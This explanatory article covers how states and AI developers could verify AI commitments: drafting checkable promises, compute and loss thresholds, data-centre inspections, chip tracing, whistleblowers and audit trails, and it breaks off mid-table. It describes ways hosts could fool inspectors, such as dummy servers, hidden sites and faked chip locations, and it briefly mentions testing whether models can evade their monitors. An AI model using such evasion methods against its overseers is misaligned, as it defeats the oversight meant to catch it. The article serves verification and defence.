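# How to verify AI commitments with inspections, audit trails, independent evaluations, hotlines and shared playbooks

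## What AI commitments say and what it takes to check one

An artificial intelligence (AI) commitment is a statement by a state or an AI developer about how it will build, test, release or report on AI. Some commitments are legally binding, and many are voluntary. Verifying one means gathering and judging evidence on whether the state or developer is keeping it. The party being checked is called the prover, and the party checking is called the verifier. In an agreement between two states, each usually plays both roles, because each wants the other's evidence and has to supply its own.

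Most of these commitments concern the making of large AI models. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, and training is the process that sets them. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer's computers feed the model enormous amounts of text and adjust the numbers so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as coding problems, a grader scores the attempts, and further adjustments make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. A training run is the computation that produces or improves a model. Compute is the computing work that goes into training or running a model, counted in arithmetic operations, though people also use the word for the chips. The figure of 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, recurs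 in AI rules, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used it as a reporting threshold.

States traditionally check each other's promises through inspections, which are visits to a site by staff of the verifier or an international body under agreed rules. Inspectors in a data centre can count the chips but cannot see what the chips computed last month, so proposals for AI add four measures to complement inspections. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of what a developer did, kept so that anyone can detect later changes or deletions. An independent evaluation is a test of a model, or of its developer's safety practices, by people the developer does not control. An incident channel, or hotline, is an agreed line for one party to warn another of a serious AI incident. A shared playbook is a plan, agreed in advance, for who does what after such an incident.

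### What states and companies have promised

Sixteen AI companies signed a set of safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. Four more companies signed later. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks by March 2025, a month after the deadline. One of the twelve, xAI, had labelled its document a draft.

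Anyone could check that part of the pledge online. The promise to hold back a dangerous model is harder to check, because an outsider would have to know what a company had measured in private and what it then decided. Each company had also written its own thresholds.

The British government has since proposed something broader. On November 30, 2026, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Nobody could verify the principle of human control as it stands. If AI agents wrote most of a company's code and staff approved the changes in batches of a hundred, two honest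 inspectors could disagree about whether humans were in control.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has proposed the most specific of the recent plans. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) appeared on the same day as Burnham's call and outlines US legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators (outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's), a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and applauds the White House's steps towards an incident hotline with China. The law would be a minimum, as Amodei writes that US states should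 be free to go further in most areas and that obeying it should not shield a company from liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these passages with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

For the speed limit, Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next one. He is worried about recursive self-improvement, in which models help build better models, faster and faster, until people can no longer follow what is happening. Anthropic has meanwhile adopted its own 14-day wait. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) says the 14-day wait could grow over time.

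### Turning a promise into a checkable claim

A verifier can check a commitment once it specifies six things: who must act, what they must do or not do, the threshold at which the duty begins, the evidence that will show compliance, the deadline, and what counts as a breach. Most published commitments specify two or three. Anthropic's commitment to a 14-day wait is a good one to practise on because it is short and unusually concrete.

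*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) reproduces the text of Anthropic's commitment. Under it, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities" before applying that model to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models".

The actor in this commitment is Anthropic, so a customer or a partner company with early access could use the new model for AI research on day two without Anthropic breaking its word. A careful draft would also bar Anthropic from giving the model to anyone else for that purpose.

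The act is harder to check, because it depends on what the research is aimed at, which no instrument can measure. Suppose an engineer asks the new model to fix a fault in the software that schedules jobs on the training cluster, and the fix makes next month's training run faster. The engineer would probably say this was not research aimed at improving future models, while a suspicious verifier would say it was. The practical solution is to replace the purpose with a list. Anthropic names the projects that count as capability research and promises that no job belonging to them will call the model. A manager could get around this by moving the work to a project that is not on the list, so the verifier needs a say in what the list contains.

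The threshold also creates a timing problem. A developer can properly measure whether a model advances the frontier of capabilities only once the model exists, but the 14-day wait starts when training ends. If the tests take a week, half the wait will have passed before anyone knows that it applied. A draft could deal with this by treating every new large model as covered until its scores come in.

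The phrase "after training" creates another problem. Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training, and one from the last week may be nearly as good as the finished model. Read literally, the commitment would let Anthropic use that checkpoint for research until training ends. A company that keeps adding reinforcement learning for months can also choose which day counts as the end of training.

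The quoted promise does not provide for any evidence. The natural candidate is a log of every internal call to the model, showing which project made it. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, who could read such a log. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes reporting how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it allocates compute. Those figures are aggregates, so they would not reveal a single forbidden project. They would be more useful for showing evaluators where to look, for example if the share of research done by AI jumped in the week after a new model appeared.

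Nor does the quoted text define a breach, and Amodei calls the whole thing an experiment. With the gaps filled, the promise might read like this (the wording is an illustration and Anthropic has not adopted it):

> A waiting period will start when Anthropic saves the first checkpoint of any new large model and end 14 full days after it registers the final version. During the wait, no job on the agreed list of capability-research projects will call the model or its checkpoints, except the run that trains it, and Anthropic will not give anyone else access for such research. The wait will end early if the model scores below Anthropic's best earlier model on agreed tests. Anthropic will give the embedded evaluators the complete call log within seven days of the end of the wait. Any call from a listed project or unexplained gap in the log is a breach.

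That version is more than three times as long as the original and much less pleasant to read, but two people with the same log could agree on whether the commitment was kept.

But checking that a commitment was kept does not show whether it is adequate. Häggström considers the 14 days almost indescribably inadequate, and the redraft would not address his complaint. He assumes, optimistically by his own account, that once self-improvement takes off, it would take six more generations of models to reach a critical level. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to 84 days. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for the law, the total would be 360 to 540 days. A verifier could check either waiting period equally well.

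By comparison, the six-week delay to pretraining is simple to check. It forbids one large, expensive, physically conspicuous activity before one date.

### An invented agreement between two states

Promises between governments raise the same drafting problems, with less trust and more lawyers. No existing treaty offers a convenient specimen, so the following agreement is invented. Two states, State A and State B, both home to companies that build frontier models, sign three clauses:

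1. Each state will declare to the other every site that holds more than 10,000 AI chips and every training run above 10^26 operations.
2. Neither state will allow the release of a frontier model before an outside team has tested it for cyber-attack and biological-weapon capability.
3. Each state will warn the other within 24 hours of a serious AI incident.

A data centre that State A has reported under clause 1 is a declared site, and any other is undeclared. The actors in all three clauses are states, although companies do nearly all the work they cover. State A can comply with clause 1 only if its law requires its developers to tell it what they are running, and State B will want to know that such a law exists before it trusts any declaration.

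The clauses are deliberately short, and each has gaps like those in Anthropic's promise. Clause 2 requires a test but sets no pass mark. A developer could learn from the outside team that its model gives real help to someone building a pathogen and release it anyway, and State A would still be in full compliance. The clause also applies only at release, so a company could run even an extremely dangerous model internally for a year without testing it. Amodei's waiting period addresses this situation. Clause 3 does not define "serious" or specify whether the 24 hours run from the incident or from its discovery. If a company notices a break-in after three weeks, a report made that day would meet the deadline if the clock starts at discovery, but would miss it by almost three weeks if the clock starts at the incident.

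Clause 1 looks the most solid of the three. It has two numbers in it, and both refer to physical things.

### The 10^26 line against Anthropic's figures

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, raised doubts about that kind of threshold. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates of the compute had typically been too high. If Anthropic had been a State A company with clause 1 in force, State A could have left most of that year's Claude models undisclosed without breaking its commitment.

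*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the count includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so the low figures do not come from leaving out a stage. However, a reply to the same forum post points out that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. If so, Clause 1 would still cover models at the very top of the range but miss many of those just below.

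The site half of the clause should act as a backstop, and a rough calculation shows how far it does. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of the mid-2020s, sustains about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training. Ten thousand of them perform 4 × 10^18 a second and need 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days, to reach 10^26. The two numbers in clause 1 therefore fit together fairly well, because anyone crossing the run threshold at an undeclared site would have to keep it busy for most of a year, though newer chips would shorten that. But an undeclared site with 9,000 chips could finish a run of 3 × 10^25 operations in a little over three months. If a run of that size is enough for a frontier model, State A can train one without declaring the run or the site, and without breaking the agreement.

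The forum post draws the same conclusion about international agreements in general, and calls it really bad news. Its example is a proposal called Plan A, under which researchers could safely publish better training methods because monitors would watch every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If small clusters are enough, publishing the methods would help people whose clusters nobody monitors.

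A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as methods improve, because models with the capabilities it was meant to catch can be built with less compute. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of *g* each year, a model that would have taken 10^26 operations when the states signed takes 10^26/*g*^*t* after *t* years. If *g* is 3, an assumed value, that is about 1.1 × 10^25 operations after two years and under 4 × 10^24 after three, both well below a threshold of 10^26.

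The obvious fix is to lower the threshold, but that draws the opposite complaint, that it would be too low. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed US safety cutoff at 10^25 operations, which he said was about 100 times below the level of leading frontier models. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, the cutoff could raise costs for smaller developers and so favour rich laboratories. Kaplan's disclosure weakens the claimed factor of 100, at least for Anthropic, but the objection has some merit. As chips get cheaper, more ordinary companies cross any fixed threshold, while the most efficient developers stay below it. A lower threshold would also make the agreement between State A and State B harder to monitor. If they cut the run threshold to 10^25 and leave the site threshold unchanged,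 a site with 10,000 chips can finish a declarable run in 29 days. To restore the old balance, they would have to declare every site with 1,000 chips, which would give them far more sites to watch.

Clause 1 also needs to say whether to add up the operations from separate training runs on the same model. A developer might pretrain a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then use another 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. Neither run exceeds the threshold on its own, but if they are counted together, the total is 1.3 × 10^26 and State A must declare the model. The clause as drafted refers to runs, so State A could argue that it has nothing to declare.

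Compute is still useful as a measure, though it no longer reliably indicates how capable a model is. It is a physical quantity, a developer knows roughly how much it will use before it starts, and it can be counted without testing a model. Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

### What a capability threshold would need

The alternative is to make the duty depend on what a model can do. That requires a measure, and the most discussed one at the end of 2026 is pretraining loss. A model predicting text gives each possible next word a probability, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next. A better predictor has a lower loss. Perplexity is *e* to the power of the loss. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the figures for his company's models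 and proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone.

For a verifier this has real attractions. Loss is a single number, and a developer can read it off during training. The trouble is how loosely it tracks what the finished model can do. Kaplan set the loss of several OpenAI models beside their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many tests into one scale. The figures are those that Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports:

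| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have practically the same loss, but their capability scores span 22 points. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning, a stage that pretraining loss does not reflect. A loss cap of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet differ less, scoring 130, 133 and 140 with nearly identical losses. Comparisons between OpenAI and Anthropic are imperfect because the companies measure loss on different data and the capability scores come from different test set-ups, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* points out. However,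 the losses for GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all come from one company's data, and differences in test conditions probably don't explain a 22-point gap. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss roughly indicates the least it will be able to do but does not bound the most, as a limit must.

Kaplan expects that a limit on loss would also lead developers to pretrain smaller models and rely more on reinforcement learning, which carries its own alignment risks. Developers could also game the limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observe in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that one could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly wherever a Z appeared, so its loss would make it look less capable than it is. They still think a perplexity limit would do some good as part of a larger set of limits.

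Loss thresholds also become outdated, and lately very fast. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. If negotiators had left a margin of 0.05 between the best existing model and the limit, it would last more than two years on the old trend but less than four months on the new one.

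Kaplan would replace the single cap with a combination of three measures: a capability score for the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors embedded in the companies would confirm the numbers. These measures are closer to what people worry about, but each is harder to check than a chip count.

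A threshold can also name a specific danger. In their safety frameworks, some developers specify in advance which capabilities they would consider intolerable without sufficient safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training create and deploy a biological weapon. A report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a possible test for this. Novices simulate the core steps of an attack, some with access to the model and some without, and testers measure how much access raises the success rate.

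Suppose State A and State B agree that a model may raise novices' success rate by no more than 15 percentage points. Testers recruit 100 novices and give half of them the model. Five of the 50 without it succeed, compared with 15 of the 50 with it. The measured effect is 20 points, which is over the limit. But with such small groups, the 95% margin of error is about 15 points either way, so the true effect could be anywhere from 5 to 35 points. State B would call this a breach, State A would attribute it to chance, and the data would not settle the dispute. Testing four times as many novices would halve the margin to between 7 and 8 points, which is still too wide to distinguish a 20-point effect from the 15-point limit.

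An agreement based on a capability threshold needs provisions that one based on a compute threshold does not. It has to name the tests, who runs them, and how much effort the testers put into drawing out the model's full ability, since a half-hearted test gives a low score. It has to say how large a margin of error the parties will accept and whether a doubtful result counts as crossing the threshold. It has to require tests at intervals during training, because testing only the finished model is too late to stop anyone from making it. It also needs a procedure for replacing tests that become too easy for newer models. Open Philanthropy warned that capability evaluations were not on track for the role that governance plans assign to them. The problem remains more than two years after Seoul. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026)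 report that the abilities that matter most for automating AI research are also getting harder to measure.

One compromise is to require a capability evaluation for any training run above a fairly low compute threshold, and to base the heavier duties on the result. The smaller developers Sacks has in mind would then usually face only that one test. In the invented case, the two governments consider this but drop it because neither will give the other's testers access to an unfinished model. They sign clause 1 with the 10^26 threshold in it.

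## What inspectors can establish and what they miss

Once clause 1 is in force, State A will send State B a list of its large data centres and training runs, and State B will want to send inspectors to verify it. Governments have checked each other's missiles and uranium this way for decades. Proposals for AI borrow heavily from those inspection regimes, including some parts that do not suit AI.

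### How inspectors check weapons

The closest model for an agreement between two states is New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 until it expired in February 2026. According to *New START Treaty*, a reference page from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, the two countries exchanged data on their weapons and bases, and each told the other within 48 hours when a missile or other item limited by the treaty left a factory. Each could also make 18 inspections a year, ten at sites with deployed weapons and eight at sites that held only non-deployed ones. On each visit to a site with deployed weapons, inspectors could count the warheads on one missile. The host could hide the warheads under covers, provided each had its own, so inspectors learned how many there were but little about their design.

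Eighteen visits a year did not cover every site. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American non-profit, puts the number of Russian sites at 35. START I, the earlier treaty, allowed 28 visits for 70 sites. A quota like this relies on uncertainty, because a host that does not know which base will be inspected next has to keep all of them in compliance.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, checks that states are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons, and much of its work is bookkeeping. Each plant gives the agency an itemised list of its material, as Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, explains, and the agency compares the list with what its inspectors find. The basic sum is:

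material that should be present = opening stock + receipts − shipments

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg, it should hold 520 kg. If inspectors measure 517 kg, the operator has to explain the 3 kg difference.

Inspectors cannot watch uranium in person all year, so they leave seals and cameras behind. Each seal has a unique identifier and shows whether anyone has tampered with it (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*). The cameras sit in housings that also reveal tampering.

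The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for challenge inspections when a suspicion cannot wait for a routine visit. A member state can demand one at short notice, at any facility in any other member state, and the host has no right to refuse. No state has ever used this power, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). This could mean the power deters cheating, or that governments find it too provocative to use.

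These methods work best at sites inspectors already know about. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) note in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the IAEA's heavy reliance on visits to individual facilities in the 1980s contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. The agency has since assessed each state using all the information it can get about that state's nuclear activities.

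### Which nuclear tools carry over

Krawec reviewed 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looked for a counterpart to each in AI model development and in compute. The tools draw on what states report, what the agency collects itself, and other sources such as news and scientific papers. Krawec judged each counterpart on how hard it would be to build, whether it needs several countries to cooperate, who would be willing to adopt it, and whether it could be running within a year. This is one analyst's assessment, and nobody has tried the tools on AI.

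The study considers three examples. The most feasible is an AI version of the agency's open-source database, which gathers news, papers and company announcements twice a day for analysts to check. The AI version could add patents and chip shipments, and independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting is the next most feasible, since AI companies already publish documents on their models' abilities and risks. An itemised inventory of every chip, server and cooling unit in a data centre would be useful, but it is the least feasible because no international body has the power to demand one.

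Krawec's ranking largely reflects how few people have to agree to a tool, rather than how much the tool would reveal. The tool ranked easiest collects what the prover has published or failed to hide. The inventory is also more feasible for State A and State B than Krawec's low rating suggests, because clause 1 already obliges them to declare their sites. They would still need an annex listing the hardware and an office to receive it.

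Bookkeeping is somewhat less effective for chips than for uranium. Uranium used in a bomb is missing from the inventory, but a chip used for a month on an undeclared training run is still in its rack with the right serial number, so an inventory check would not reveal the misuse.

### A visit to a data centre

Suppose State A declares a site with 12,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and State B sends a team to inspect it. Avellar and Grunewald set out a procedure for American checks on exported chips that would work here with few changes.

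Before the inspectors travel, State A sends the list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, the delivery records, and the names and credentials of the staff who will guide them. Without the serial numbers, inspectors could confirm only that the building contains many chips.

On site, the team checks the number of servers against the map. It then draws a random sample of serial numbers and reads them off the hardware. A small sample is enough to detect large-scale cheating. If State A has moved 5% of the chips elsewhere and left dummies in their place, a sample of 60 will include at least one dummy about 95% of the time, because 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95. Detecting a 1% substitution with the same confidence takes a sample of about 300. This works only if the inspectors choose the sample themselves and can recognize a dummy.

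In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors accused three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the case, the scheme allegedly involved showing inspectors non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers instead of the real ones. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. Inspectors should therefore check who is showing them round, make sure the equipment runs, and look closely at the stickers. A stronger test is to power up a chip and have it answer a challenge with the secret cryptographic key that its maker built into it, because that key is much harder to copy than a label.

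The team also looks for opened cases and checks any seals from the last visit. Repairs will have broken some of the seals. A study that Avellar and Grunewald cite found that operators replaced about 0.45% of such chips a year. At this site that would be 54 chips, or about one a week, which is few enough that State A could reasonably log every replacement.

Inspectors can check for undisclosed hardware by measuring power use and cooling capacity. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a figure of about 10 megawatts (MW) for 10,000 H100s, which are GPUs, the usual kind of AI chip. This site should therefore draw about 12 MW at full load. If the meter reads 20 MW, or the cooling plant is big enough for 20 MW, there may be another 8,000 hidden chips. But if the expected load is uncertain by 10%, State A could hide 1,200 extra chips within the error. A low reading proves little,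 since the chips may have been idle.

Finally, the inspectors take photographs stamped with the time and place and write up any discrepancies. They can then say with some confidence that the declared chips were there and working on the day of the inspection.

### Runs that fit between visits

Clause 1 also covers training runs, but visits are much less effective at detecting them. At the rate assumed earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, a site with 100,000 chips reaches 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. With one visit every 91 days, State A could complete three undeclared runs between two visits. If it made only one run, and State B chose the date of its visit at random, inspectors would have a 29/91, or about 32%, chance of arriving during the run.

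With 10,000 chips, the run takes about 290 days, so at least three quarterly visits would fall inside it. The visits would hardly help, because inspectors would find the right chips busy and drawing full power, just as they would if the site were answering customers' questions. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power data alone cannot separate AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. No published study gives the rate of false alarms.

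Putting inspectors on the site permanently would close the gap between visits. The US has stationed resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Resident inspectors would notice trucks removing chips, but they could not tell by looking what the chips were computing. To find out, State B would need something that records data traffic at the site.

### Checking from a distance

Video is a cheap substitute for a visit. Fixed cameras can monitor the racks all year, or an employee can carry a camera through the building while an inspector abroad gives directions. Avellar and Grunewald rate both methods as moderately effective and in-person visits as highly effective. Their main worry is that AI can now generate convincing video in real time, so the inspector might be shown a data centre that does not exist. To make this harder, the inspector can ask without warning to see a particular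 rack, or have the employee hold up a code issued moments earlier. Fixed cameras can film one another and cryptographically sign their footage.

These precautions help show that the video is live. They are less effective at detecting dummy servers, because the verifier's staff cannot touch the equipment. Video is therefore more useful for following up on an in-person visit than for replacing the first one.

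State B could also test the chips more directly by picking serial numbers at random and requiring State A to deliver those chips to State B's embassy within 24 to 48 hours. State A would struggle to deliver a chip in time if it was secretly running in another country. Removing a few chips for a week would hardly disturb a large site. However, the check would work only if embassy staff could recognise a relabelled chip.

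The other method estimates a chip's location from how quickly it replies. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip answers with its built-in key, and the server times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so an answer within 5 milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 750 km away. Owners can make the location less certain by slowing the reply. If the verifier has allowed for ordinary network delays, they can also make a distant chip look closer by using unusually fast lines. Someone who takes over the server can fake the measurement. The method also requires chips to be switched on and connected, so it does not work while they are in transit or in a warehouse. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the chips' software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Nvidia is developing a version. A bill in the US Congress,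 the Chip Security Act, would require some form of location check on exported AI chips, and a House committee passed it unanimously in March 2026.

### Looking for undeclared sites

None of this helps with a data centre that State A has left off the list. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail as the amount of compute worth hiding shrinks. Their estimates, for sites whose owners make no special effort at concealment, show why:

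| Size in H100s | Power | What an analyst sees from above | Data centres this large or larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers on a small building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

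In one experiment that fits this pattern, software that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its test set and missed all four of the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten admit that a single analysis is weak support for a cut-off, and intelligence agencies may do better. Still, the result is a problem for the example agreement, because the 10,000-chip threshold in clause 1 is about the smallest size that satellites can reliably find. If the two states cut the run threshold to 10²⁵ and the site threshold to 1,000 chips to match, they would be promising to declare sites that neither could spot from space.

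Electricity records can reveal a building that draws the same large load day and night, but that building could be a cryptocurrency mine. The US government has identified 137 such mines in its own country, some using up to 500 MW. A state checking on another would also need that state's utilities to hand over the records, or spies to obtain them. An owner who expects a search can put the chips underground, pump the heat into a lake, or build inside a power plant, where a large load attracts no attention. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can fully rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100 chips, though the larger one would be difficult to hide.

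A verifier can also use sales records to trace chips from the factory, because very few companies can make advanced AI chips. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further tracing would leave roughly a million unaccounted for, still enough for a hundred sites of 10,000 chips. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is, and Epoch's catalogue of large data centres located only about 15% of the chips.

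Export checks are meant to trace individual chips from factory to rack through invoices, shipping documents and warehouse logs. Tracing gets harder once distributors pass the chips to many small resellers, and careful smugglers forge the paperwork. Customs data can reveal a surge of chip imports into a country whose known data centres do not need them, and bank reports can reveal unusual purchases. Buyers avoid these checks by using shell companies, older chips or chips made in their own country.

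Insiders can reveal hidden sites. For example, an electrician who has wired one can give its address, which no meter reading shows. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays people who report financial crime 10–30% of the penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. In one case that Wasil and colleagues describe, three insiders shared $83 million for exposing the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch. An insider at a secret state laboratory risks far more than losing a career, so Scher would also offer asylum to the whistleblower's family. A government can respond by keeping the team small and cutting off its contact with outsiders. Regular private interviews with staff would make that harder at declared sites, but inspectors can't interview staff at a site they don't know about.

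### Research that fits in one server

A promise such as Anthropic's 14-day wait restricts research, which can take far less compute than training a frontier model. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a study of the technical innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half took fewer than eight H100s to develop, or around 10²¹ operations in total. Eight H100s fit in one server and, at the rate assumed above, would perform that many operations in under four days, using about as much power as a few electric kettles. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

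Scher's June 2026 catalogue lists 28 ways to check whether limits on AI research are being followed. Eight of them, including whistleblowers, interviews, search warrants and sting operations, are for uncovering secret projects. Twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves, and these include resident auditors, software that reviews research code, and statements signed by several employees that no forbidden work is under way. Five concern what declared chips are doing, and three aim to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. Scher ranks the methods informally and marks five of the 28 as helpful but not verification in the usual sense.

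Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the most effective ways to find secret projects. This seems right, since a single server reveals so little. There are also fairly few people to watch, perhaps tens of thousands of researchers with the relevant skills. And many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually want a big cluster. If that cluster is a declared site, inspectors could review the training code there for unpublished methods. Scher considers this one of the more valuable checks, although it doesn't cover large clusters that are themselves secret.

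Verification that relies on people gets weaker as AI takes over the research. If models can propose ideas, write the code and run the experiments, a secret project needs chips but few experts, and it would have fewer employees who might report it.

### Staff, secrets and sovereignty

Inspections take a lot of labour, and the agencies that might run them are short of staff. The US export-control agency cannot fully carry out its existing checks. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency for 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald say that even this would not be enough. They propose that accredited private auditors do much of the work. That may suit export controls, but one state is unlikely to trust an auditor hired by another.

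The nuclear figures are more encouraging. The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites in 2024, and its inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That many days would allow four visits a year, each lasting three and a half days, to 1,000 large data centres. On the estimates in the table, that could cover most of the world's data centres above 10 MW. Staffing is therefore a weak objection to periodic visits at large sites, but a much stronger one to permanent inspectors, since 14,000 days would keep one inspector year-round at each of only 38 sites. Staffing is also an objection to setting the threshold low enough to include thousands of small sites.

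Companies will object that inspectors could steal trade secrets, and governments will worry about spies. Chips can be counted without exposing secrets, much as covers let New START inspectors count warheads without seeing their design. Inspectors can read serial numbers and power meters without seeing any code, and State A can insist that State B keep the inventory confidential. It is harder to verify what the chips computed, because the evidence is often the secret itself. Scher suggests that software could analyze the code and report to inspectors only whether it breaks the rules. State B would then have to confirm that the software had checked all of the code and that nobody had manipulated its result.

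Sovereignty is the hardest of the three, because an inspection depends on the host letting inspectors in. Russia stopped New START inspections in August 2022, blaming American travel restrictions, and suspended its participation in the treaty the following February. It said it would keep to the limits on warheads, but American inspectors could no longer count the warheads. DeCamp (2026) reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* that by late September 2026 the two countries had no nuclear arms treaty in force and had not begun talks on a new one.

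Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that Iran has not let the IAEA back into the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes another plant, at Isfahan, that Iran declared last year and has never let inspectors see. In January the IAEA (2026) warned Iran that without declarations and access it could not conclude that no nuclear material had been diverted. Iran blamed the attacks and continuing threats. The agency's wording is careful, since denying inspectors access removes evidence of compliance but does not prove a violation.

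Supporters of inspections reply that both sides give up some privacy, so each gets something in return. They add that satellites need nobody's consent, which is why arms treaties since the 1970s have forbidden the parties to interfere with each other's satellites. Satellites help much less with AI than with missiles, however, because they can find a large data centre but cannot show what it is computing.

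Scher warns that governments could misuse search warrants and monitoring of researchers for political repression, and considers whistleblower channels much safer. State A and State B could restrict these powers to named sites and purposes. They could also agree that refusing a visit for more than, say, 14 days is itself a breach. State B still could not force its way into a site, but it could object without first proving what was inside.

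## Building an audit trail that cannot be quietly changed

Between inspections, State B relies mostly on State A's own account of how State A used its chips. An audit trail makes that account hard to rewrite. State A's developers record each job as it happens, and the same day State A sends State B a short fingerprint computed from the records. The records stay in State A. If State B later asks to see a record, it can check whether anyone has edited that record since the fingerprint was sent.

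### What to record

Each clause of the example agreement needs its own records:

| Clause | What State A's developers record | What the record helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| 1, training runs | For every job: start, end, number of chips and chip-hours, plus fingerprints of the code version, the training data and the checkpoints saved along the way | How large a run was, and whether two jobs trained the same model |
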